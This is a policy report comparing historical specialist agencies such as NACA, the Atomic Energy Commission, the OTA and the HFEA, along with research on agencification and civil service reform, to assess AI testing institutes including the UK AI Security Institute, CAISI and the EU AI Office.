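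The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create human embryos outside the body, or do research on them, without a licence from the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing in 1991. In recent years the HFEA has had about 70 staff and a budget of roughly £8m, most of which clinics pay through fees for each treatment.

The 1990 act is unusual in giving people with no career in the field most of the say over whether the HFEA allows a technique. The chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions must make up less than half of the other members. The HFEA relies on its own scientific staff and outside reviewers to judge what a technique does.

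The authority has dealt well with at least one technique that nobody foresaw in 1990. Scientists in Newcastle wanted to prevent some inherited diseases by replacing a woman's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. Ministers asked the HFEA to assess the evidence, and its expert panels reported several times from 2011. Parliament voted to allow the treatment in 2015, the authority licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017, and the doctors reported eight healthy births in 2025. The process was slow, but each decision was made by a body entitled to make it.

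The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority's ordinary supervision has been less impressive. After a clinic in Leeds used the wrong man's sperm, an official review in 2004 criticised the authority's inspections as well as the hospital. In 2007 the High Court found that the authority had unlawfully obtained warrants to search a London doctor's clinics. It also has little control over "add-ons", the extra treatments that private clinics sell to IVF patients, often with little evidence that they work. It cannot fine clinics, so it has few options between warning a clinic and threatening its licence.

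In 2010 the UK's new government proposed abolishing the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), along with many other public bodies, and giving its work to general health regulators. Most respondents to the consultation wanted to keep it, and ministers dropped the plan in 2013.

### The five agencies side by side

| | Steamboat inspectors | NACA | Atomic Energy Commission | OTA | HFEA |
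|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1838, reformed 1852, merged 1932 | 1915–58 | 1946–75 | 1972–95 | 1990 to now |
| Prompt | Boiler explosions | Europe's lead in aviation | The atomic bomb | Congress lacked its own experts | The first IVF births |
| Size | Nine supervisors plus local inspectors (1852) | Up to 8,000 staff and $117m a year | About 7,000 staff and over $2bn a year | About 200 staff, $22m a year | About 70 staff, £8m a year |
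| Source of experts | People with experience of steam | Graduates trained in-house | Wartime bomb project | Small core, contractors and panels | Own staff and outside reviewers |
| Power | Could keep boats from carrying passengers | None | Licensed reactors | None | Licenses clinics and research |
| Who acted on its work | Boat owners | Manufacturers and the military | Power companies | Congress, sometimes | Clinics; Parliament on new techniques |
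| Main source of bias | Owners paid the inspectors until 1852 | Industry joined the committees | Had to promote nuclear power | Party politics | Clinics pay the fees |
| Ending | Absorbed by the Coast Guard | Became NASA | Split in two | Lost its funding | Still operating |

### Did advice without authority last?

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) lasted 43 years without any power, so an advisory body can survive for a long time. Manufacturers wanted its results because copying a better wing shape helped them sell more aircraft, and the air force that bought those aircraft had a reason to defend NACA's budget. Readers of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could ignore its work without harm to themselves, and some of them were better off when it published nothing.

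An AI testing institute finds flaws that companies want to fix, but it also produces findings that should delay a profitable launch. NACA's history suggests that companies will keep supporting the first kind of work. The second is more like the OTA's reports on missile defence. The danger is that the institute will gradually do more of the work its customers like.

Legal authority made an agency's work hard to abolish. Someone still had to license reactors after Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, and someone still had to inspect ships after the Steamboat Inspection Service disappeared. The OTA had no such duty for another agency to take over. A foundation's grant to an advisory body can therefore lose its effect after a single budget vote, and a grant for drafting good legislation may have a longer-lasting effect than one for hiring more advisers.

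Authority alone, however, achieved little. The inspectors of 1838 could refuse a certificate, but they had no test for weak boilers and no incentive to refuse the owners who paid them. By 1852, inspectors had both a test and an independent income. A government would repeat the mistake of the 1838 law if it gave an AI regulator the power to stop a release before anyone had a reliable test for dangerous models.

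### Promoting and policing the same industry

The Atomic Energy Commission is the clearest example of the danger of making one body both promote a technology and regulate its safety. Its experts knew about the safety problems and often said so, but their superiors also had to deliver nuclear power and could treat safety objections as obstacles to that goal. More expertise would not have solved this, since the commission already had more of it than anyone else.

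Industry can influence a regulator even when the regulator has no formal duty to promote it. The $5 inspection fee gave owners direct power over inspectors, because they could take the next fee elsewhere. HFEA clinics also pay their regulator, but they have much less influence because they cannot choose a different one. The influence on NACA was less direct and took decades to develop, as the people it worked with every day came to decide what counted as useful work.

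Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI both began in departments that also want AI investment. This conflict of interest matters less while the institutes only test and advise, because a company can't lose a licence over their findings. It would matter much more if a government gave an institute the power to stop a launch and left it under a minister responsible for AI growth. Moving the institute at that point would be sensible, and easier than waiting until the public had stopped trusting it, as Congress did with the nuclear regulator.

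### How much they relied on the rest of government

All five agencies depended on other parts of government, but usually on only a few. The steamboat inspectors needed instruments from other officials. In 1921 NACA received $73,500 from naval aviation, more than a third of its own budget, and paid the Bureau of Standards $40,000 for research its staff could not do. The HFEA could assess mitochondrial treatment but had to wait for Parliament to make it legal, and the OTA needed committees that would read its reports before voting.

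The 1838 law is the best support for broad reformers among the five, but also a warning to them. Congress relied on existing institutions, with judges choosing the inspectors and lawsuits punishing careless owners. The judges were competent to run a court but had no particular skill in choosing people who understood boilers. These institutions therefore did little for steamboat safety until Congress added a specialist service.

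The Atomic Energy Commission relied least on other departments. It had its own laboratories, security system and even towns, and a single friendly committee of Congress supervised nearly everything it did. This independence made it very capable, but it also meant that few outsiders knew enough to challenge it. Other departments can improve a specialist body by disagreeing with it, but only if some of their officials understand the subject. A funder who has already paid for a strong AI institute might therefore next pay for a few technical staff in the legislature or the courts.

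### The agencies that are missing

All five agencies lasted long enough for people to write histories of them. Many similar bodies failed early or never opened, and a study that leaves them out has a selection bias that makes specialist agencies look more successful than they were.

Several attempts to make steamboats safer before 1838 achieved little. Philadelphia's city council set up a panel on boiler explosions, but the state legislature ignored its recommendations. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and five other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state and had almost no effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Charleston ordered its own inspections after the steamer *Home* sank in 1837, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history, but these could not help passengers who boarded elsewhere.

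NACA itself was nearly never created, which would have left historians without it to study. President Taft appointed a commission in 1912 to plan a national laboratory for aeronautics, but its bill failed in the House in early 1913. Roland's account suggests that one congressman blocked it because it had come through the wrong committee. Two years later, supporters skilfully attached a similar proposal to a navy bill, which became law without anyone mentioning the proposal on the floor of either house.

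Some bodies failed after they had opened. The US government set up an Ethics Advisory Board in 1978 to review research on IVF, and let it lapse in 1980. Federal funding for IVF studies still required the board's approval, so American researchers could not get any until Congress changed the law in 1993. A National Center for Health Care Technology, created in 1978 to judge which medical treatments were worth paying for, lost its funding within a few years, after doctors and equipment makers lobbied against it. Both bodies dealt with the same kind of problem as the HFEA or the OTA, but most lists of technology agencies leave them out.

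Suppose that legislators propose twenty new agencies, five last long enough for historians to write about them, and four of those five do useful work. Someone who reads only the histories would estimate an 80% chance of success, but a funder who backed one of the twenty proposals at the start had a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be smaller. The funder would also lose less money than the failure rate suggests, because an agency that never opens spends very little.

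Relying on famous cases also biases the sample in the other direction, because historians write more about boiler explosions and reactor meltdowns than about agencies that quietly prevent accidents. And all five cases come from two rich countries with old legislatures and established courts, so they provide little evidence of how a specialist body would perform in a weak state.

Researchers would get a fairer sample by tracking every technology agency that legislators formally proposed in a given period, including those that failed in committee. For AI, they could start now, while the officials who drafted the unsuccessful proposals still remember why they failed.

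## What studies find about separate agencies and general reform

Famous agencies are a poor guide to how an ordinary one performs, because historians mostly write about those that lasted. Researchers can do better by comparing dozens or hundreds of organisations. They have many to compare because since the 1980s many governments have moved tasks such as paying benefits and collecting taxes out of ministries and into separate agencies, a change scholars call agencification. These agencies have their own heads and some control over their money, staff or methods, but a minister still sets their goals.

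An AI institute need not be legally separate in this sense. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department but has similar freedom over pay. Research on agencies therefore tests part of the case for specialist bodies, the claim that a unit does better work when it is exempt from the ordinary rules.

### Do separate agencies perform better?

Britain has one of the longest records of using separate agencies. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government began moving routine civil service work into executive agencies, and by 2001 they employed 57% of civil servants. In the late 1990s agencies' performance against their targets was satisfactory or better in 88% of cases. But ministers chose the targets, and James (2003), in *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*, found that work the targets did not cover suffered.

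The Benefits Agency, which paid social security, processed claims faster than before. But fraud and error still took about 7% of social security spending in the mid-1990s, and about a quarter of the people entitled to its main benefits did not receive them. By 2001 its administrative costs were 9% higher in real terms than when it opened. It also shared information poorly with its parent department, which contributed to a serious failure over state pensions. James concluded that agencies had made it harder for parts of government to work together.

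Problems of this kind do not show up in any one agency's results, so some researchers compare whole countries. In *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, Overman and van Thiel looked at 20 countries and found that agencification had a negative effect on both the output and the efficiency of the public sector. One of their measures divided a score for government performance by the share of national income that the government spent.

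The comparison cannot show whether agencies or poor performance came first. *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies* (Meijer, 2016), a master's student's review of Overman's doctoral dissertation on the same question, notes that the data described each country at a single time. Some post-communist governments may have created agencies because their ministries were already performing badly. Meijer also found that in seven of the eight sectors where agencies had spread before 1980, they were associated with better public sector performance. He suspected that agencies suit services that resemble a business, which governments moved into agencies first.

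Reviews and surveys give a similarly mixed picture. Dan (2013), in *The effects of agency reform in Europe*, found that agencies often improved their internal processes and paid more attention to results and users. But concerns about fragmentation, coordination or instability appeared in 46% of the studies he reviewed. *New Public Management Reforms in Europe and their Effects* uses a survey of 7,247 top officials in 20 countries. Flexible employment and treating service users as customers were associated with better perceived performance, while creating agencies had no clear relationship with it. Many of the officials had helped to run the reforms they were judging, which makes their lack of enthusiasm for agencies more striking.

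### What agencies pay for the things they buy

Purchasing allows a more exact comparison, because almost every public body buys things and EU law requires governments to publish their larger contracts. Cingolani and Fazekas (2019), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, collected about 750,000 contracts that central government bodies in Germany, Spain and the UK awarded between 2006 and 2016. Agencies awarded just over 14,000 of them.

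The researchers matched agency contracts with contracts from other central government bodies in the same country, pairing those similar in product, value, year and type of buyer. They then compared discounts, meaning how far the winning price fell below the reference price officials had set before firms bid.

| Agencies compared | Discount, other bodies | Discount, agencies | Difference in percentage points |
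|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.6% | 9.4% | +2.8 |
| Under six years old | 6.6% | 8.5% | +2.0 |
| Six years or older | 6.7% | 11.9% | +5.2 |
| UK | 1.4% | 1.7% | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Germany | 4.3% | 3.5% | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Spain | 10.4% | 17.7% | +7.3 |

Cingolani and Fazekas conclude that agencies need time to become professional, because older agencies gained far more than newer ones. But the average gain came entirely from Spain, whose agencies account for 1,207 of the 2,784 agency contracts in the price comparison. The British and German agencies did no better than other bodies.

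The gain from age may also partly reflect which agencies survived. Spain's government closed many of its new agencies or took them back into ministries after a change of party. If it kept the better ones, the survivors would appear to have improved with age even if none had.

Agencies in Britain attracted about two more bidders per contract than other bodies, but took 256 days to choose a winner, compared with 209 days for the others. In ordinary times, a better price may justify the delay, but not for a team that needs computing power during an emergency. The estimates leave out the cost of setting up the agencies and coordinating them afterwards.

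Vining, Laurin and Weimer (2014), in *The longer-run performance effects of agencification*, give some support to the idea that agencies learn. They followed 13 agencies in Québec for ten years and found efficiency gains that became smaller each year and eventually levelled off. An agency that learned this way would still be better after ten years than after two. The UK AI Security Institute dates from 2023, so it would count as a young agency in the Spanish, German and British comparison, and a funder should not yet expect its administration to be better than a ministry's.

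### Tax authorities in Africa

Tax collection should be a clearer test, since revenue is easy to count and every government wants more of it. Starting in the 1980s, many African governments moved tax collection from the finance ministry to a semi-autonomous revenue authority, often encouraged by the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or Britain's aid department. The new authorities could usually pay more than the civil service and dismiss staff more easily.

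Early studies, including some by the IMF, credited semi-autonomous revenue authorities with higher revenue. Later work was more cautious. *Can 'Pockets of Effectiveness' trigger public sector transformation in Africa?* (Roll, 2011) cites research that judged their contribution modest at best. Statistical comparisons disagree. *The Power to Tax in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Ebeke, Mansour and Rota-Graziosi, 2016) found a large gain in revenue. *Tax innovations and public revenues in sub-Saharan Africa* (Ahlerup, Baskaran and Bigsten, 2015) found a gain that did not last, and *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, 2019) found no robust gain.

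Studies disagree partly because governments seldom changed one thing at a time. Suppose a country collects 12% of national income in tax, then sets up a revenue authority and introduces value added tax within two years, and revenue rises to 14%. Nobody can tell from that country alone how much each reform contributed. Researchers can compare it with similar countries, but sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than 50 countries, and the result depends on which ones they treat as similar.

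Ghana's experience suggests that separation may not be essential. According to a study that Roll describes, the country's Internal Revenue Service improved through basic changes to how it organised its work, without much autonomy. He also reports that other kinds of executive agency in developing countries tend to improve for a "honeymoon period" and then decline, as established interests adapt to the new body and find ways to use it. The European finding about older agencies is nearly the opposite, most likely because courts, auditors and parent ministries in richer countries do more to keep an agency honest.

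### Good offices in weak states

Some public organisations perform well in states where most do not. Researchers call them pockets of effectiveness. They are the best evidence that a government can do one thing well without fixing everything first, as supporters of a specialist AI body believe.

Leonard (2008), in *Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States*, gathered the explanations that other researchers had offered and sorted them into five groups:

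- good management and leadership
- the nature of the task
- the way reformers went about the change
- political institutions
- the interests and power of groups in the wider society

Most of the explanations came from a handful of case studies. The largest statistical study Leonard found covered 150 local organisations for rural development and suggested that management mattered more than context. But it left out government agencies and included only organisations that somebody had already written about. Leonard thought politics was the deeper cause. Everyone knows roughly what good management looks like, so he asked why so few agencies practise it, and concluded that powerful groups have to want the agency to work.

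Leonard argued that an agency finds it easier to perform well if its benefits are large, quick and easy to see, and go to a group that knows it is benefiting. Farmers can easily see that a vet has cured a sick cow, but not that a vet has prevented an outbreak. AI testing is closer to prevention, because success means that a disaster does not happen. But Leonard also thought that respected professionals with good jobs open to them elsewhere are better able to resist political interference, and AI testers have many other job offers.

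In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin McDonnell studied high-performing groups in Ghana, including one in the finance ministry, and compared them with cases from China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. She argues that they succeeded by bringing together enough people who shared a commitment to doing the work properly, and by giving them some control over hiring and daily routines. One good official surrounded by indifferent colleagues usually gives up or leaves. Some of her groups were teams inside ordinary ministries, so a government can sometimes get the benefits of such a group without creating a separate agency.

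*Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-Building and Development in Africa* (Hickey, 2023) brings together studies of finance ministries, central banks, revenue authorities and other bodies in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. Their performance changed with the politics around them. Leaders protected an office while they needed it, for instance to satisfy lenders, and interfered more when they had to reward supporters before a close election. An AI institute could likewise lose its protection once the minister who championed it leaves.

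Researchers who study "pockets of effectiveness" mostly start with offices that already have a good reputation, so their work has the same selection bias as histories of famous agencies. McDonnell and Hickey give good reasons to think that like-minded staff and political protection matter, but a funder cannot use their work to estimate the odds of success.

### Do good offices improve their neighbours?

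If a good office's habits spread to other offices, a grant to a specialist body would also support broad reform. Roll set out three ways this could happen: politicians or voters might see the results and demand the same elsewhere, other officials might copy what works, or staff might take their habits to new jobs.

He found little sign of any of them. Politicians in the countries he studied wanted only a few services to work well. Officials who had risen through personal connections had no reason to copy an office that promoted people on merit. And people who left a successful agency could find better jobs than those in ordinary ministries.

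Roll thinks pockets can even weaken the offices around them, because they tend to attract the most committed officials from ministries. Higher pay also causes resentment. In Tanzania the government cut civil service jobs by 27% between 1992 and 2000 while paying staff in its new agencies several times what ordinary officials earned. Roll's conclusions about pockets were preliminary and relied mainly on two Nigerian agencies, a food and drug regulator and an agency that fights human trafficking. He still thought both worth supporting for their own sake, since the regulator had probably saved several thousand lives by removing counterfeit medicines.

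He names one important exception. Some East Asian governments built a few capable agencies to promote economic growth, left other parts of the state corrupt for years, and gradually extended merit-based hiring to the rest. Their leaders believed they needed growth to stay in power. So a few capable agencies can start wider reform where politicians want them to.

An AI institute probably takes fewer people from other departments than these agencies did, because many of its recruits come from companies and universities. Even so, losing two data scientists to the institute would hurt a tax office that has only three good ones. Funders could reduce the harm by paying for secondments in both directions, so that some testers spend a year in a department that has to act on their findings.

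### Reforming the whole civil service

Programmes to improve an entire civil service have a weak record. *Public Sector Reform* (2008), a report by the World Bank's own evaluators, compared countries that borrowed for reform between 1999 and 2006. Performance usually improved where the loans supported budgeting and accounting, tax administration or transparency, but usually did not where they supported changes to the civil service itself. Changes to pay, promotion and staff numbers threaten more of the people who have to carry them out than a new accounting system does.

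Because countries choose to borrow and the bank chooses whom to lend to, the evaluators could not measure exactly what the loans achieved. Comparing types of reform is still informative, since the same governments often attempted several at once. Leonard reported in the same year that donors had come to agree that reforming a whole civil service was worth attempting only in rare, very favourable conditions.

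Reforms have also had disappointing results in rich countries. *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (Hood and Dixon, 2015) examines three decades of UK central government reforms that promised better government at lower cost. The number of civil servants fell by about a third, but administration costs rose by about 40% in real terms, and complaints and legal challenges rose sharply. Hood and Dixon concluded that government ended up costing a bit more and working a bit worse.

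Total public spending roughly doubled over the same period, so administration costs fell as a share of it. People may also have complained more because complaining became easier. Nobody knows how the British government would have performed without the reforms. But the figures do show that the reforms saved nowhere near as much as ministers advertised.

Narrower reforms allow a better comparison because governments often introduce them in some offices first. In the 1880s the United States began to require competitive exams for many federal jobs that politicians had handed out as rewards. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, found that post offices covered by the reform made fewer delivery errors and became more productive. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that under the same law the exams brought people with better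 professional backgrounds into customs offices but did not make collecting revenue any cheaper. The same hiring rule can therefore improve one service much more than another.

### Managers, buyers and the freedom to decide

Comparing offices that follow the same rules shows what reformers can change without a new law. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied about 4,700 projects, such as wells and small buildings, that 63 organisations in Nigeria's federal civil service were supposed to complete. Independent engineers had inspected each project, so the researchers did not have to rely on the organisations' own reports. About 38% of the projects had never started.

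They then surveyed officials about how managers ran each organisation. Organisations that gave officials more freedom to make decisions completed more projects. Those one standard deviation above average on this measure, which is high but not exceptional, had a completion rate about 18% higher. Those equally far above average on monitoring and performance incentives had a rate about 14% lower. Close monitoring may have rewarded officials for good paperwork instead of finished wells.

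Good organisations may trust their staff more, so the Nigerian survey cannot prove that freedom caused the better results. An experiment in Pakistan gives stronger evidence. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues studied officials in Punjab province who bought everyday goods such as stationery. Some were randomly chosen to submit fewer documents and have more cash to spend without prior approval. Those officials paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. Bonuses for good purchasing had much less effect.

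Individual officials make a large difference too. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, examined 16 million purchases by Russian government bodies, using the text of the contracts to compare prices for nearly identical items. Some officials bought for several organisations, and some organisations used several officials, which let the researchers separate the effects of each. Together, officials and organisations explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in price, depending on the estimate.

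They also found that the same policy could have opposite effects depending on how effective the buyers were. When Russia gave domestic manufacturers an advantage in some government auctions, prices rose where buyers were effective, because the policy discouraged some firms from bidding, and fell where buyers were ineffective. A ministry that issues one rule on buying AI services to every department could see similar differences.

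Richer, less corrupt states can also have some offices that are far less efficient than others. *Productivity and efficiency of central government departments* found large differences in efficiency between Dutch departments from 2012 to 2019, and no technical progress over that period. A funder could therefore try to improve government in a rich country by helping its weaker departments work like its better ones, without first designing an ideal civil service.

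### What applies to AI

The evidence, above all the Punjab experiment, is stronger for changing specific management practices than for overhauling the whole civil service. A reformer preparing for AI would do better to test changes to a few practices, such as who can approve an urgent contract, in some departments first.

Separate agencies have not consistently performed better. They did better in Spain, worse or no better in most other comparisons, and sometimes better only for a while. The freedoms that matter seem to be the ones officials use every day, which a minister can grant inside a department or withhold from a legally independent agency. Funders who want to create an AI unit should look less at its legal form than at whether its staff can buy computing power and choose colleagues without months of approvals.

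It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. Most of the offices did routine work with a countable result, such as a finished well or the price of paper, while AI testers have to judge systems that nobody fully understands. The case for giving testers freedom may therefore be stronger, since a manager cannot write down in advance what to look for. But this is an inference, because nobody has compared AI institutes that differ in how much freedom their staff have.

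The gains would probably also be smaller in richer countries. Nigeria had many projects that nobody had started, which isn't true of even the worst departments in London or The Hague. Cheaper purchasing also doesn't make a government ready for a crisis, as Britain's rush for protective equipment in 2020 showed.

The Nigerian result on monitoring does not justify leaving AI testers unsupervised. In Nigeria, engineers could see whether a well existed, but completion rates would not reveal that an AI tester had leaked a company's secrets or gone easy on a future employer. An AI institute needs firm controls on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but it can give its testers wide freedom over how they do the technical work.

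## What the AI institutes have done, and whether anyone acted on it

However much freedom an AI institute gives its testers, their findings matter only if decision-makers act on them. A developer might fix a flaw, another agency might use the findings in its own work, or a government might make a different decision about a model.

Three bodies now have enough of a record to compare. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the American testing centre, both date from November 2023. The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act.

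| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66m a year, plus £120m promised in October 2026 | Up to $10m a year from Congress, plus a $10m loan over two years | About €46m at the start, from existing EU programmes |
| Legal position | Unit of a government department, with no powers over companies | Unit of NIST, with no law of its own and no powers over companies | Unit of the European Commission, which can demand information, test models and impose fines |
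| Main outputs | Tests of models, testing software, research | Tests of models, with public reports until June 2026 | Code of practice and guidelines for developers |
| Documented uptake | Developers fixed flaws; the national cyber agency works with it | Developers fixed flaws in 2025; little effect on decisions in 2026 | Most large developers signed the code |

The body with the strongest legal powers has the smallest public record of testing, and the country with most of the leading AI companies spends the least.

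### The British institute

The British government announced £100m in spring 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI institute, two years before the £240m in the 2025 Spending Review. Mint puts the institute's annual budget at about £66m, slightly above the £60m the department had planned, and describes it as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

No act of Parliament created the institute. Ministers could close it, merge it or change its job without a vote.

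In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, free of charge, and companies and independent researchers now use it. The institute also provides staff for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries.

The best evidence that anyone acted on the institutes' findings comes from AI developers. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response. That month, Anthropic reported that a finding from government testers had led it to redesign some of its safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute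 and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

The companies choose what goes into these documents, and they gain from showing that a government has checked their products. So the record is good evidence that the institute finds real problems, but the companies had every reason to fix these flaws.

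The institute relies on relationships for its influence inside government. It partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that defends British networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These links get the institute a hearing that its legal position as an advisory unit does not guarantee, but they could disappear quickly, since a new prime minister may bring a new adviser.

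It is harder to name a British decision that would have gone the other way without the institute. The October Budget is one candidate, because ministers put more money into cyber defence after the institute warned about Mythos. But the Australian hack and the PHP flaws would also have given them reason to do the same.

### The European office

The EU AI Office has legal powers that neither of the others has. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can require documents from a developer, test a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them a year later. By December 2026 those powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time to judge how the office will use them.

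The EU AI Office's main product so far is a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with nearly a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

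No voluntary testing programme has obtained commitments as broad as these, and a company that signs must write down how it will assess and limit the most serious risks. But the signatories with the most advanced models already had their own safety policies, so signing may have changed little. The office is also still building its technical capacity. In 2025 it offered outside firms a contract worth about €9m to help evaluate models, which suggests it could not do all the work with its own staff.

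Outside the United States, only the British institute had early access to Mythos. The EU did not get it despite its legal powers, because the main ones had not yet taken effect and the AI Act mostly applies to models offered on the European market. A company that does not release a model can still choose which governments to show it to, and an institute it already knows and trusts may then learn more than a regulator.

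### Why the budget ratios differ

Published comparisons put the British institute's budget at about six to ten times the American one's. The ratio varies mostly because writers use different figures for the American budget.

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for CAISI for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the centre may get less. Transformer also counts a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI can spend over two years. Adding half of the loan gives about $15m for this year.

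Congress created the fund in 2017 so that federal agencies could replace old computer systems and repay all or part of the money from later budgets. It is a typical tool of broad administrative reform, but here it supports a specialist body. A loan is less useful than an appropriation of the same size, because when the two years end, the extra $5m a year stops and CAISI may have to start repaying the money. If it had to repay everything over five years, it would owe $2m a year, a fifth of what Congress now gives it.

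At about $1.33 to the pound, the ratios fit the following budgets.

| Source | Published ratio | British budget that fits | American budget that fits | Calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Almost six to one | £66m ($88m) | $15m, with the loan | 5.9 |
| AP | About eight to one | £60m ($80m) | $10m, without the loan | 8.0 |
| Winter and Bullock | Roughly ten to one | £66m ($88m) | $10m, without the loan | 8.8 |

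The pairings are an inference, since the writers do not show their calculations. Britain appears to have spent six times as much as the United States in 2026 if the loan counts, and eight or nine times if it does not. The $10m equals about £7.5m, slightly more than the £6m that Winter and Bullock's ratio implied. The new British money will widen the gap. If the £120m lasts three years, Britain will spend about £106m a year, or $141m.

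### CAISI's year

CAISI began 2026 in a fairly strong position. It had survived a change of president, and late in 2025 it had published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

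Its supporters in Congress wanted to write the centre into law so that a future president could not close it with a signature. At a hearing in January, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said he would introduce a bill, arguing that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, supported the idea but wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards, according to MeriTalk, a news site about federal technology. On 26 February four senators, two from each party, introduced their own bill. It would also give the government wider authority to hire technical AI experts and require NIST to develop ways of testing AI systems by attacking them, MeriTalk reported.

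In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Some officials thought the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was the reason. Chris Fall replaced him.

In May the Commerce Department took down a web page announcing that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by Hindustan Times).

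President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It created a voluntary system in which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models, and it gave officials 60 days to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. About a week later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. A national security memo from the same period named the officials who would deal with AI threats and left CAISI out. Some people in the administration complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

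The ban stopped CAISI's public reports, but CAISI continued testing models and advising agencies in private. Those reports had let outside researchers check its methods and buyers compare products. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make the centre permanent, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100m a year, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule barred the bill from authorising more than $20m. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it new powers.

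The committee's vote did not add money to CAISI's budget, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend money and a separate appropriation has to provide it. The bill would not require companies to let the centre test their models, or officials to read the results. Under a longer draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, CAISI would license private auditors and frontier developers would have to use one, although they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. That draft stalled because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats opposed doing so.

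Fall left after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Closer to the White House

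On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing the news site The Information, that three senior officials from the centre would start answering to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the arrangement as informal, citing two former officials. The centre still had no permanent director.

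Critics who see a loss of independence told AP that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, or let politics decide questions about hacking and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thought that treating model safety as a national security matter would lead to more secrecy and neglect of risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

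Other people expect the centre to gain influence. White House officials decide what happens to frontier models. They may finally listen to a testing team that reports to them, and perhaps give it a bigger budget. Staff in a NIST bureau far from those officials can write an excellent report that no decision-maker reads. The British institute owes much of its influence to people who work close to the prime minister.

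The critics currently have the better evidence. Cairncross had the centre's reports stopped in June, and in January Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, so neither of its new managers has championed its public testing. The British comparison is also limited because the British institute still publishes much of its research. A team can be close to power and keep some independence if outsiders can read its work, but the American centre lost that protection before it moved.

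The hopeful reading may still prove right, because the administration has since set up other structures that could use a testing team. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other senior officials. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027.

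A government body would have to judge whether those auditors were any good, and CAISI is the obvious candidate. But the accord could equally make the centre redundant. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP why government testers would be needed if companies hired their own evaluators, whom they can dismiss or refuse access.

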